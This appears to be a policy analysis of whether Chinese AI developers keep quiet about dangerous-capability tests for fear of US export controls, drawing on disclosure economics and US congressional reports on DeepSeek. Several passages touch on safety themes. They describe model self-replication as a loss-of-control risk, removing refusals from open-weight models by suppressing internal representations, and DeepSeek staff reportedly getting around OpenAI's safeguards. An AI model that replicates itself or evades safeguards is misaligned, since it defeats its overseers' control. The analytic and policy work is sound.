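# US export controls and Chinese AI developers' silence on dangerous capabilities

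## The claim, the developers and the US controls

Leading US AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major models. These reports often cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or operate beyond its makers' control. Chinese developers publish very little of this kind. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed releases by nine leading Chinese AI companies up to September 2026. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one near the best available) with public tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

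One possible explanation for Chinese AI developers' silence about dangerous capabilities is that they worry about how the US government would react. It restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and blacklists individual Chinese firms, and many people in the US want it to do more of both. A Chinese company that announced that its model could help design a pathogen would give them an argument for tighter restrictions.

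That sounds plausible when told quickly. To test it, it helps to split it into four claims:

1. The developer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities.
2. The results are worrying.
3. Publishing them would make US restrictions more likely or more severe.
4. The developer stays silent for that reason.

The explanation works only if all four conditions are true of the same firm. A firm has no bad results to hide if it never ran the tests, or if it ran them and found its model harmless. A firm that US restrictions do threaten could still be keeping quiet for an unrelated reason, such as its regulators or investors at home. It is hard to check even whether a firm ran the tests. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays a press report of unpublished risk tests at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, but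 that report relies on unnamed sources.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to mass harm. Developers with safety policies mostly track the same few capabilities. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, and abilities that would let a model operate without people, such as self-replication and AI research.

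A plain example of each:

- **Biological.** Someone with a little laboratory training is trying to grow a dangerous virus and the cultures keep dying. The model works out from a description of the failure what to change.
- **Cyber.** Given the source code of a widely used web server, the model finds a flaw that nobody had noticed and writes a program that uses it to take over the machine.
- **Autonomy.** A model running on a company's server copies itself to another machine and starts itself there, without anyone having told it to.

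Chinese officials have also written about the last of these. An AI safety framework issued in 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources and replicate itself, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how far a model can get with tasks like these when the testers are trying to make it succeed. Many of the policies METR compared include a commitment to testing that does not underestimate the model. Chinese institutions run such evaluations. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones of increasing risk. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged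 in the yellow zone, but it added that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling. Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute, however, and the claim examined here is about the silence of commercial developers.

Chinese rules require most new public-facing models to be registered with the government and pass a battery of tests before release, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). The rules mainly address political and social risks, such as deepfakes of political leaders, "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and chatbots that make users psychologically dependent or endanger children. Content-safety tests of this sort check what a model will and won't output, so a model that declines every question about pathogens would do well, and the testers would learn nothing about its capabilities in that area.

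This gap matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the refusals. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, published in the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), describes a way to do this without retraining the model. The user finds the internal representations associated with refusing and suppresses them. The model keeps its underlying capabilities, which are what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures.

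In an earlier post, from May 2026, Inferential Gap notes that Chinese regulations do not require dangerous-capability evaluations. The regulations apply to services offered to the public, but not to models a company uses internally or weights it uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. California and New York, by contrast, have passed laws on frontier AI that push large developers towards transparent safety practices. Chinese rules therefore leave a firm free to publish nothing about bioweapons, and that alone makes its silence a weak sign of any particular motive.

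### What US controls can do to an AI developer

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send a controlled item abroad has to apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the system. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

The most important controlled item for AI developers is the chip. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training large language models and of the equipment for making them, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan described Chinese AI labs, especially start-ups, as short of computing power because of the controls combined with limited capital. Leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have named the shortage as a main reason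 their models trail US ones, according to Inferential Gap.

The Entity List names organisations to which US companies cannot ship goods, software or technology without a licence, and such a licence is likely to be denied, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Listing also makes it harder for a firm to join international safety dialogues and research collaborations, because Western organisations worry about the legal and publicity risks of dealing with it. Inferential Gap makes this point about Z.ai, and The Wire China (2025) reported a similar worry when the Trump administration blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that had hosted discussions among the heads of China's AI start-ups.

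Cloud computing complicates export controls because a developer that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in someone else's data centre. US officials therefore have reason to care who the customers are and what they take away. In July 2026, BIS was investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting illegal access to advanced US chips to train their models, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

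If a frank safety report led Washington to tighten the general chip rules, every Chinese developer would suffer, including competitors of the firm that wrote it, whereas an Entity List placement would affect only that firm. So if fear of US controls keeps firms quiet, the Entity List seems to deserve more attention than the chip rules.

Commerce can also act very quickly and without a published rule. In April 2025 it used a private letter to impose a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to The National Law Review, the only public record of the requirement is Nvidia's filing to investors. Sales had resumed by July, again with no public document. In June 2026 another unpublished letter required Anthropic to get licences before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos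 5, which had been out for only days. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Anthropic is a US company and had the models on its own servers, whereas Washington has no comparable way to recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. Still, the episode would give a Chinese executive little reason to expect much warning.

### The chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026 Commerce loosened the rule for China by moving exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip though not the company's newest, to case-by-case review. According to the National Law Review, an export must meet nine certifications, one of which caps the volume based on shipments within the US, and cloud companies that receive the chips must commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. That commitment seems to rule out renting the chips to a developer and then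 handing over the finished model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any of the newly allowed chips, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Lohn attributed this to Beijing's apparent policy of building up the domestic chip market even if that causes shortages in the near term. Smugglers were still getting some chips into China. Lutnick spoke three months after the rule took effect, so his statement does not show how many chips arrived later in the year.

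This slightly weakens the hypothesis. A developer has little reason to fear losing H200s that it isn't getting, so the chip rules gave Chinese developers less to protect in the spring of 2026 than the word "licence" might suggest. They could still lose rented computing capacity abroad, access to US software or, if Beijing relented, future licences.

The US could readily impose harsher rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended US export law to model weights trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around US chips. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it never removed the text. It could revive the rule without a notice or comment period, according to The National Law Review. The department promised in its regulatory plan to issue a replacement by the end of September 2026, but did not make clear whether it would cover models as well as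 chips. Members of both parties in Congress are also pushing to restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment, an effort OpenAI reportedly supports, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

By June 2026 the Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A month later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration was almost certain to add some Chinese technology companies. He also noted that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. A developer trying to predict the consequences of a safety report in the summer of 2026 had to consider a US policy that had loosened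 in January, stalled through the spring and become threatening in July.

### Four developers and where they stand

**DeepSeek** is a start-up in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, startled investors so badly that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in June 2026, but only because the US government had held back its listing.

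**Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It has been on the Entity List since 2025.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes **Moonshot**, the maker of the Kimi models, as a start-up backed by Alibaba. It appears not to have been on the list in mid-2026, but in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after US officials accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5.

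**Alibaba**, a large technology company, develops the Qwen models, which by September 2025 had become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. It too appears not to have been on the list in mid-2026.

If fear of a listing drives silence, it should affect these firms differently. DeepSeek had a specific, pending threat to avoid. Z.ai had already suffered most of the harm a listing could do, so a frank report could hurt it less. The effect on Alibaba is harder to predict. Its large cloud business presumably gives it more to lose from a listing than a start-up has, but it also has more money and computing power to absorb the loss.

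### Who has put the hypothesis forward

No named analyst seems to have made the full argument that Chinese developers run dangerous-capability tests, get worrying results and suppress them for fear of US controls. No Chinese developer seems to have publicly given fear of controls as a reason for withholding results either. The motive is an inference from the firms' situation.

The developers have not said that they have this motive, but that is weak evidence against it, since a firm acting on it would be unlikely to say so. Outsiders who talk to Chinese lab staff and have written about the gap give other reasons, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

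Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, comes closest among named analysts to supporting the claim that publication would raise the risk of restrictions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that American anxiety about losing a race to China leads people to "overreact to" selective evidence of Chinese strength. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the US needed stricter export controls so as to be further ahead. If she is right about the mood, a Chinese report of a dangerous capability would be badly received. But she writes about evidence of Chinese AI progress in general, and does not discuss what Chinese firms leave unpublished or why.

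The advocates she has in mind include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay in September 2026 warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He called for keeping the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) that China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering and the state-run *Global Times* called it a plan for containment. Anthropic had made a similar case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, which urged policymakers to tighten controls on computing power for Chinese labs. These arguments rest on how capable Chinese models are or might become, and developers advertise those capabilities themselves when they publish benchmark scores. A developer's admission that its model could help make bioweapons would add something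 to the case, but advocates were already making it without one.

One version of the worry belongs more to Beijing than to the companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese firm that published an alarming result could be seen at home as conceding that it is. Attributing a firm's silence to fear of export controls alone would therefore be a mistake, since the displeasure would come from its own government.

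Other observers explain the silence with little or no reference to US controls. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, attributes it to pressure within China. As Chang and Hsiao summarise her view, a model with a reputation for risk has trouble with regulators and investors there, whereas US firms publish risk reports partly to help raise money. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode recorded after two weeks of conversations with Chinese researchers and company leaders in July 2026, guesses that setting standards is the government's job and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own safety framework. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* raises the possibility that officials stop firms that want to disclose.

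The May 2026 post by Inferential Gap is the most detailed of these accounts. Its author had found no safety evaluation results in the latest release documents of eight leading Chinese developers, and offers three reasons why they do so little about extreme risks. The first is that many of their staff find catastrophe scenarios far-fetched, or expect the government to step in if models ever become that dangerous. The second is that developers have few outside incentives to do safety work, since China has no counterpart to the American network of safety non-profits and donors. The third is that firms that are behind and short of chips would rather use their computing power to catch up. The author is unsure how much weight each reason deserves.

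That list includes US restrictions but not fear of them. The chip controls make computing power scarce, and large-scale evaluations use a lot of it, so a developer under pressure to catch up skips the evaluations. On this account, export controls help to produce the silence through this shortage, and the developer has no worrying results to hide because it never ran the tests.

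## When a firm gains by withholding a test result

Whether a developer gains by withholding a worrying test result depends on what outsiders conclude from its silence. Economists have studied this question, which they call voluntary disclosure, since around 1980, mostly in the case of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their best-known finding is that hiding bad news doesn't work under ideal conditions. The explanation for Chinese developers' silence can therefore be right only if at least one of those conditions doesn't hold.

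### Why silence can give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. He can leave the box unlabelled, or write something vague like "at least six", but he can't lie. A buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if he has no competitors.

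Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm and its regulator, which is close to the case of an AI developer and the US Commerce Department.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose every developer has tested its model and given it a danger score of 1, 2 or 3, where 3 is the most dangerous and each score is equally likely. Each developer wants to look as safe as possible. Officials know every developer has a score but don't know what it is, so they assume a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

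1. If everyone is silent, officials assume a score of 2. A developer with a 1 looks more dangerous than it is, so it publishes.
2. The developers still silent have scores of 2 and 3, so officials now assume 2.5. A developer with a 2 publishes.
3. Only developers with a 3 are left, so officials know that silence means 3.

Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the developer with the worst score gains nothing by staying silent, because officials treat it as they would if it had published its score.

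Milgrom's proof excludes cases where the decision-maker resolves in advance to ignore what he hears. Milgrom thought this unreasonable for a buyer, but it may be more realistic for a government. An official who would tighten controls whatever a Chinese developer reported is in effect ignoring the report. Reporting a result then neither helps nor hurts the developer, whether the result is reassuring or frightening.

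### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling happens only if outsiders can easily check a firm's claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" is more like the boast. It covers everything a user might try, and a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe. US officials might reasonably doubt such a claim from a Chinese company. Open weights reduce this problem because outsiders can repeat the test.

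Grossman also warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model is the standard treatment of that case, and Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present it as one of the two main ways to stop the unravelling.

With the same three scores, suppose that publishing any result harms a developer as much as looking 0.6 points more dangerous. If everyone starts out silent, the developer with a 1 still publishes, because it gains a full point. Officials then assume 2.5 for the rest. The developer with a 2 would gain only half a point by publishing, so it stays silent and the process stops there. If the harm were equal to 2 points, even the safest developer would stay silent.

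A fixed burden like this applies whatever the test result is. Chinese regulators who disliked any public talk of catastrophic risk would impose one, since even a reassuring report raises the subject. US restrictions would work differently, because officials would presumably react only to a frightening report.

The other way to stop the unravelling, according to the slides, is uncertainty about whether the firm has anything to disclose. Milgrom assumed that the decision-maker can tell when someone is withholding facts, and noted that one could drop this assumption, but kept it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) presents the best-known model of what happens without it. In that model, investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

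Suppose that six of twelve developers have not tested their models. Of the six that have, two scored 1, two scored 2 and two scored 3. Officials can't tell who has tested. The developers that scored 1 or 2 publish, for the same reasons as before. The other eight stay silent. Six of them never tested, and their models have an average danger of 2. The other two scored 3. The average danger for the silent group is therefore (6 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 2.25.

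So officials treat a silent developer as a 2.25. A developer with a 3 gains by withholding its result, because officials can't tell it from the untested developers and it looks much safer than it is. An observer who accused all eight of hiding something would be wrong about six of them.

Withholding a result works better when fewer developers have tested. If only a tenth had not tested, officials would read silence as 2.75, and hiding a result would gain a developer little. If nine-tenths had not, officials would read silence as about 2.04. Chinese rules do not require the tests, so officials in Washington have no reason to assume that a silent developer has run them.

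Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has information. The more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds. The press report of unpublished risk tests at DeepSeek gave US officials a similar way to find out. If they believed it, they should read DeepSeek's silence more harshly than the silence of a developer they had heard nothing about.

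In the twelve-developer example, however, a third of all developers publish reassuring or middling results, but Inferential Gap found no such results from any of the eight it examined. If each had a one-in-three chance of publishing, all eight would stay silent only about 4% of the time. If only a tenth of developers had tested, that figure would be about 58%.

These proportions are invented, but they show that a silence this complete is hard to explain by developers with bad results passing as untested. Most developers may not have tested, or nearly all of those that did may have got bad results. Developers may also have some reason not to publish even a reassuring result.

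Unlike Grossman's apple seller, who already knows what is in the box, a developer has to spend money and computing power to find out what its model can do, and it can decide not to. If it feared US restrictions, it might skip the tests so that there would be no result to leak. Fear of US controls would then explain the silence, but the first of the four claims, that the developer has tested its model, would be false. From outside, this developer would look just like one that had never thought about testing.

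### Weighing the benefit against the risk

The examples so far count only what officials believe about a model. A developer worried about export controls cares more about what they would do to it. If it considers only its own interests, it publishes a result when

**B > Δp × L + C**

- **B** is the benefit of publishing, such as trust from customers or credit with researchers.
- **Δp** is the added chance of a US restriction: the chance if the developer publishes, minus the chance if it stays silent.
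- **L** is the loss the restriction would bring.
- **C** is every other cost of publishing, including trouble with regulators at home.

In an example with invented numbers, B is 30, L is 1,000 and C is 0, in any unit of money. If publishing adds five percentage points to the chance of a restriction, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 30, so the developer stays silent. If publishing adds only one percentage point, the expected loss is 10 and the developer publishes. The break-even point is three percentage points.

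The possible loss is so much larger than the benefit that a small difference in the probability of an Entity List placement can change the decision. No executive can estimate that probability to within two or three percentage points, so two sensible people at the same company could look at the same test result and reach opposite decisions.

Other terms in the rule can produce the same silence. If Δp is zero and C is 35, the developer stays silent even though the US plays no part in its decision. Sarah Sun attributes the silence to pressure from regulators and investors at home, which corresponds to a high C. Inferential Gap points out that China lacks a network of safety non-profits and donors, which corresponds to a low B. An outsider can infer from a tested developer's silence only that B did not outweigh the combined terms on the other side of the rule.

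Dye's 1985 paper calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings, and says there are obvious explanations for why firms rarely disclose it. A test result that could get a developer blacklisted would be proprietary in this sense. It is harder to show that the loss the developer fears would come from Washington and not from somewhere else.

#### What lowers the added risk

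Δp depends on what officials would know anyway. Suppose the chance that they restrict a developer is 10% if they don't know its test result and 15% if they do. Δp is then 0.05. If an outside body such as CAISI tests the model and publishes the same finding, the developer's chance of restriction rises to 15% whether or not it publishes its own result, so Δp is zero.

Even the prospect of an outside test has some of this effect. If the developer thinks there is a 60% chance of one, its own report matters only in the other 40% of cases. Δp falls to 0.02 and the expected loss falls to 20, which is less than the benefit of 30, so the developer publishes.

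By this logic, a developer that releases open weights has less to gain from silence than one that keeps its model on its own servers. But Δp may not fall to zero, because a company's own admission is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a test by a rival government. An admission may also cover things outsiders can't see, such as a model used only internally.

Being on the Entity List also lowers Δp, because Commerce can't add a firm that is already there. Suppose that four of the five percentage points in the example were the chance of being listed. For a firm in Z.ai's position, Δp drops to 0.01, so the firm publishes. It still has something to lose, because the US could, for example, impose financial sanctions or restrict American companies' use of its models, and a frank report might also end any hope of getting off the list.

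The rule leaves out the losses that tighter chip controls would cause the developer's competitors. A self-interested developer would ignore those losses, but they would give its competitors and the Chinese government a reason to press it to keep quiet. The developer would experience this as pressure at home, which belongs in C, but US controls would be the original cause, so "fear of Washington" and "fear of Beijing" are not fully separate.

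### When customers want what officials fear

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, notes that models of what firms choose to disclose typically treat the market as a single representative consumer of the information. But an AI developer has at least two audiences, and they can want opposite things.

This is clearest for cyber capabilities. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do will pay for a model that is good at it. A US official may see the same skill as a threat to American companies. Publishing a high score pleases the bank but alarms the official. If the developer publishes nothing, the bank may assume the model is weak, and the official may assume it is dangerous.

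Biology is different. Drug companies want models that know a lot of biology, but no legitimate customer wants help with a weapon. A frank report on whether a model can give such help might earn its developer some trust, but would do little to sell the model.

As an invented example, suppose publishing a high cyber score brings a developer 60 in new business, while reporting a biological result frankly brings 30 in goodwill. Suppose also that each disclosure adds five percentage points to the chance of a restriction that would cost the developer 1,000. The expected loss from each disclosure is 50, so the developer publishes the cyber score and withholds the biological result. Fear of US controls therefore explains silence about biology more easily than silence about cyber.

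The developer could try to inform customers without alarming US officials. It might show cyber results privately to large customers, or publish a benchmark score as evidence of coding skill without mentioning attacks. Showing results privately is safer, since officials can read published scores too. But some officials may react less strongly to a published score than to a company describing its own model as dangerous.

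This kind of selective disclosure has some theoretical support. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and in one equilibrium the seller always reports the most favourable ones. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers an explanation of why managers who could make credible announcements disclose only part of what they know. A developer could similarly publish coding scores and refusal rates but leave out tests of what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. But a developer with two audiences first has to decide which of them should find the reported facts favourable.

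### Five predictions

Verrecchia also warns in his survey that disclosure research has no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each examine a small piece of the problem. The predictions below come from the decision rule and the examples above, so they are rough tendencies. "Listed" means on the Entity List, not on a stock exchange.

1. **Developers with reassuring results publish them.** Such a report gives US officials no new reason for a restriction, and it separates the developer from those that may be hiding something.
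2. **Listed firms are more open than unlisted ones.** A frank report adds less to their risk.
3. **The silence extends to cyber benchmark scores.** Officials who worry about cyberattacks can use a benchmark score against a developer almost as easily as a safety report.
4. **The silence deepens after US scrutiny rises.** When officials are looking for reasons to act, a frank report is likelier to supply one.
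5. **The silence weakens once outsiders publish the same facts.** The developer's own report then tells officials little that they didn't know.

Other explanations lead to some of the same predictions. The table compares three of them: that developers haven't run the tests, that they fear regulators and investors at home would see them as risky, and that they regard safety standards as the government's responsibility.

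| Prediction | No tests run | Fear of a risky reputation at home | Safety left to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish reassuring results | No | Yes | No |
| Listed firms are more open | No | No | No |
| Developers withhold cyber benchmark scores | No | Possibly | No |
| Silence deepens after US scrutiny rises | Yes, if computing power gets scarcer | Yes, if Beijing becomes more defensive | Possibly |
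| Silence weakens after outsiders publish | No | Yes | No |

Reassuring results help distinguish developers that are hiding bad results from those with nothing to report. They don't show whom a developer is hiding bad results from, because a reassuring result would please Chinese and American regulators equally. The prediction is also hard to check, since outsiders can't count the reassuring results that developers never published. And if US officials wouldn't believe a reassuring result, a developer has little reason to publish one, even if it withholds bad results because it fears Washington.

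The difference between firms on the US blacklist and other firms is the most distinctive prediction, because none of the three rival explanations gives a reason for it. A Chinese investor, for example, has no obvious reason to worry less about a dangerous model because its maker is blacklisted. But only one of the four developers described earlier, Z.ai, is on the list. If it turned out to be more open, something else about the company might be the reason.

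Cyber scores offer more evidence, because developers publish benchmark results with most major releases. A developer that skips dangerous-capability tests because its staff find catastrophes far-fetched, or because it is saving computing power for products, has no reason to hide a good cyber score. If Chinese developers advertise such scores, fear of US controls becomes a less likely explanation for their silence about cyber. This is weaker evidence about biology, where there are no customers to impress. If they leave out cyber scores, the most likely innocent reason is that the scores were poor.

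If Chinese developers published less about dangerous capabilities after US pressure rose, that would be weak evidence that fear of US action was the cause, because other things change at the same time. Models become more capable each year, so the results get more worrying even if US policy stays the same. Tighter chip controls also leave developers with less computing power for tests. One way to separate fear from a shortage of computing power is to look at a threat that doesn't affect the supply of chips, such as talk of adding a particular company to the Entity List. Fear should make that company more cautious right away, whereas a shortage would take time to develop. This test only works for a developer that has published something before, since one that never has can't publish less.

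A developer's response to a published outside test is hard to predict, because the test also changes the benefit of speaking. Customers who have already read the result learn little from the developer's version. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outside test cuts Δp from 0.05 to 0.01 but cuts B from 30 to 5. The expected loss is now 10, which still exceeds the benefit, so the developer still says nothing.

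The findings are mixed here too. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that public information can lead a manager to disclose more, which they describe as contrary to common intuition. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, study a manager who must decide what to disclose before she knows what the news will report, when the news may be false. Their model has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule about what to disclose.

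A Chinese developer preparing a release is in a similar position. It doesn't know whether a US agency will test the model, what the agency will find or whether anyone will believe the findings. Two developers with the same result and the same fears might make different choices, so one company's decision to speak up or stay silent after an outside test is weak evidence either way. A developer that never ran the tests would have no results of its own to add, however much outsiders published.

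## What US lawmakers and officials have used as evidence

A frank safety report could bring restrictions on a Chinese developer only if US officials or lawmakers used it as evidence. Officials have already blacklisted Chinese AI organisations and lawmakers have asked for much more, but they have rarely cited results from dangerous-capability tests as a reason. This counts against the hypothesis, though less than it seems to, because Chinese developers had published almost no such results to cite.

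The fullest example is *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 16 April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek released R1. It covers one developer and ends with a list of export controls, so it is close to what a worried Chinese executive would have in mind.

### The case against DeepSeek

The committee reported four findings:

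- **User data.** The DeepSeek app records chats, device details and even how a person types, and sends the data to China. The committee took part of this from DeepSeek's own privacy policy. It also relied on Feroot Security, whose researchers found links on the login page to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US Defense Department counts as a Chinese military company. The committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went that way.
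- **Censorship.** The chatbot changes or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics 85% of the time. This figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models.
- **Distillation.** DeepSeek very probably trained its model on the outputs of US models, against their owners' terms of use. Here the committee relied on meetings with US industry leaders and a written statement from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.
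- **Chips.** DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, according to an estimate by SemiAnalysis. The committee added reports of arrests in Singapore over chip smuggling and of a Commerce Department investigation. Half the chips in the estimate were H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence when SemiAnalysis made it.

None of this evidence concerns a dangerous capability. The committee reported no test of whether R1 could help someone grow a virus or break into a computer, or whether it could run without human control. It criticised the app's security because someone might intercept DeepSeek users' data. The evidence against the company that comes closest to involving a weapon is that a man who taught its founder did some research on drone swarms.

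In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none of them. The committee cited Cisco's post about this test in its endnotes, but only to support its claim that DeepSeek sends data to China. The test measured refusals, which reveal little about how capable a model is. Still, a committee looking for evidence that R1 was dangerous could easily have used the result.

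Nine days later, the committee said in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare and surveillance. This allegation was about who used the tools, and the committee gave no measure of how useful they were for cyberattacks.

In its press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85% of its responses, but the committee's report gave that figure only for politically sensitive topics. A developer might reasonably worry that a safety report would lose its qualifications in the same way. "We could not rule out some help with virology" could become "helps build bioweapons" in a press release, even if everyone who read the original understood it.

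### What the committee wanted done

The first of the committee's two recommendations has ten parts, most of them about chips. The committee wanted to give BIS more money, extend controls to other chips such as the H20, and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted chipmakers to build in a way to check where their chips are, and it wanted a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models.

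Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* dates the government's new licence requirement for the H20 to 15 April, the day before the committee published its report.

One of the ten proposals would make a developer's self-report directly relevant to export controls. US rules at the time identified powerful AI models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The committee wanted BIS to add definitions based on what a model can do, such as "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons". The committee also proposed controls on remote access to models trained with US chips.

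If BIS had adopted both ideas, a Chinese developer that trained on Nvidia chips and then reported that its model gave real help with a pathogen would have come close to certifying that the model met the definition. No other document discussed here links a self-report to a restriction so directly. But this was one proposal in a long list, and the committee argued for the others without it.

The second recommendation was to prevent "strategic surprise", meaning a Chinese advance in AI that the United States had not prepared for. The committee treated DeepSeek's arrival as a warning. It wanted agencies to monitor Chinese progress towards artificial general intelligence, develop standard benchmarks, and plan for adversaries' use of AI in a conflict. It also wanted a more senior Defense Department official to take part in export-control decisions, to give national security more weight.

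A frank report on dangerous capabilities could help or hurt the Chinese developer that publishes it. The agencies would learn something they wanted to know and be less likely to be surprised, but the Defense Department's official could also quote the report in the next argument over chips. Silence doesn't solve the developer's problem either, because a committee that fears being surprised has little reason to worry less about a company that publishes nothing.

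### DeepSeek's own publications as evidence

Some of the evidence against DeepSeek came from the company itself. Besides the privacy policy, the committee's endnotes cite a 2024 engineering paper on Fire-Flyer, a computing cluster that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company. The committee used the paper, along with Chinese press articles, to show that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

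In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, complained that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get nearly frontier-level performance out of weaker chips. As evidence he quoted a sentence from an Nvidia record, according to which DeepSeek's V3 model had needed only 2.788 million hours of chip time for its full training. DeepSeek had put the same sentence in the abstract of its V3 technical report a year earlier to advertise its efficiency. Moolenaar took the figure as a sign that Nvidia had undermined the controls.

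A Chinese developer's publications can be used to argue for tighter controls, which supports the third claim. But these publications were about hardware and efficiency. A DeepSeek executive who had followed these cases would have learned to be careful about publishing chip details well before worrying about virology.

In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of it, according to a report that the House Select Committee on the CCP published that spring. The second claim is one official's prediction and doesn't show that DeepSeek removed anything.

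Moolenaar's letter also drew on a test of R1 by CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company that had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers. When a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese government finds sensitive, such as the Uyghurs, R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not say why. The result shows a risk to people who use R1 to write software, but does not measure how much R1 would help an attacker.

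Moolenaar cited CrowdStrike's test to argue for restricting the use of Chinese models inside the United States. His argument about chips relied instead on evidence of military use. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, had found Chinese procurement records suggesting that the armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models, and other reports described the models' use in military hospitals and mobilisation offices. Moolenaar wanted Commerce to enforce the ban on military users strictly, even if that ended all exports of H200 chips to China.

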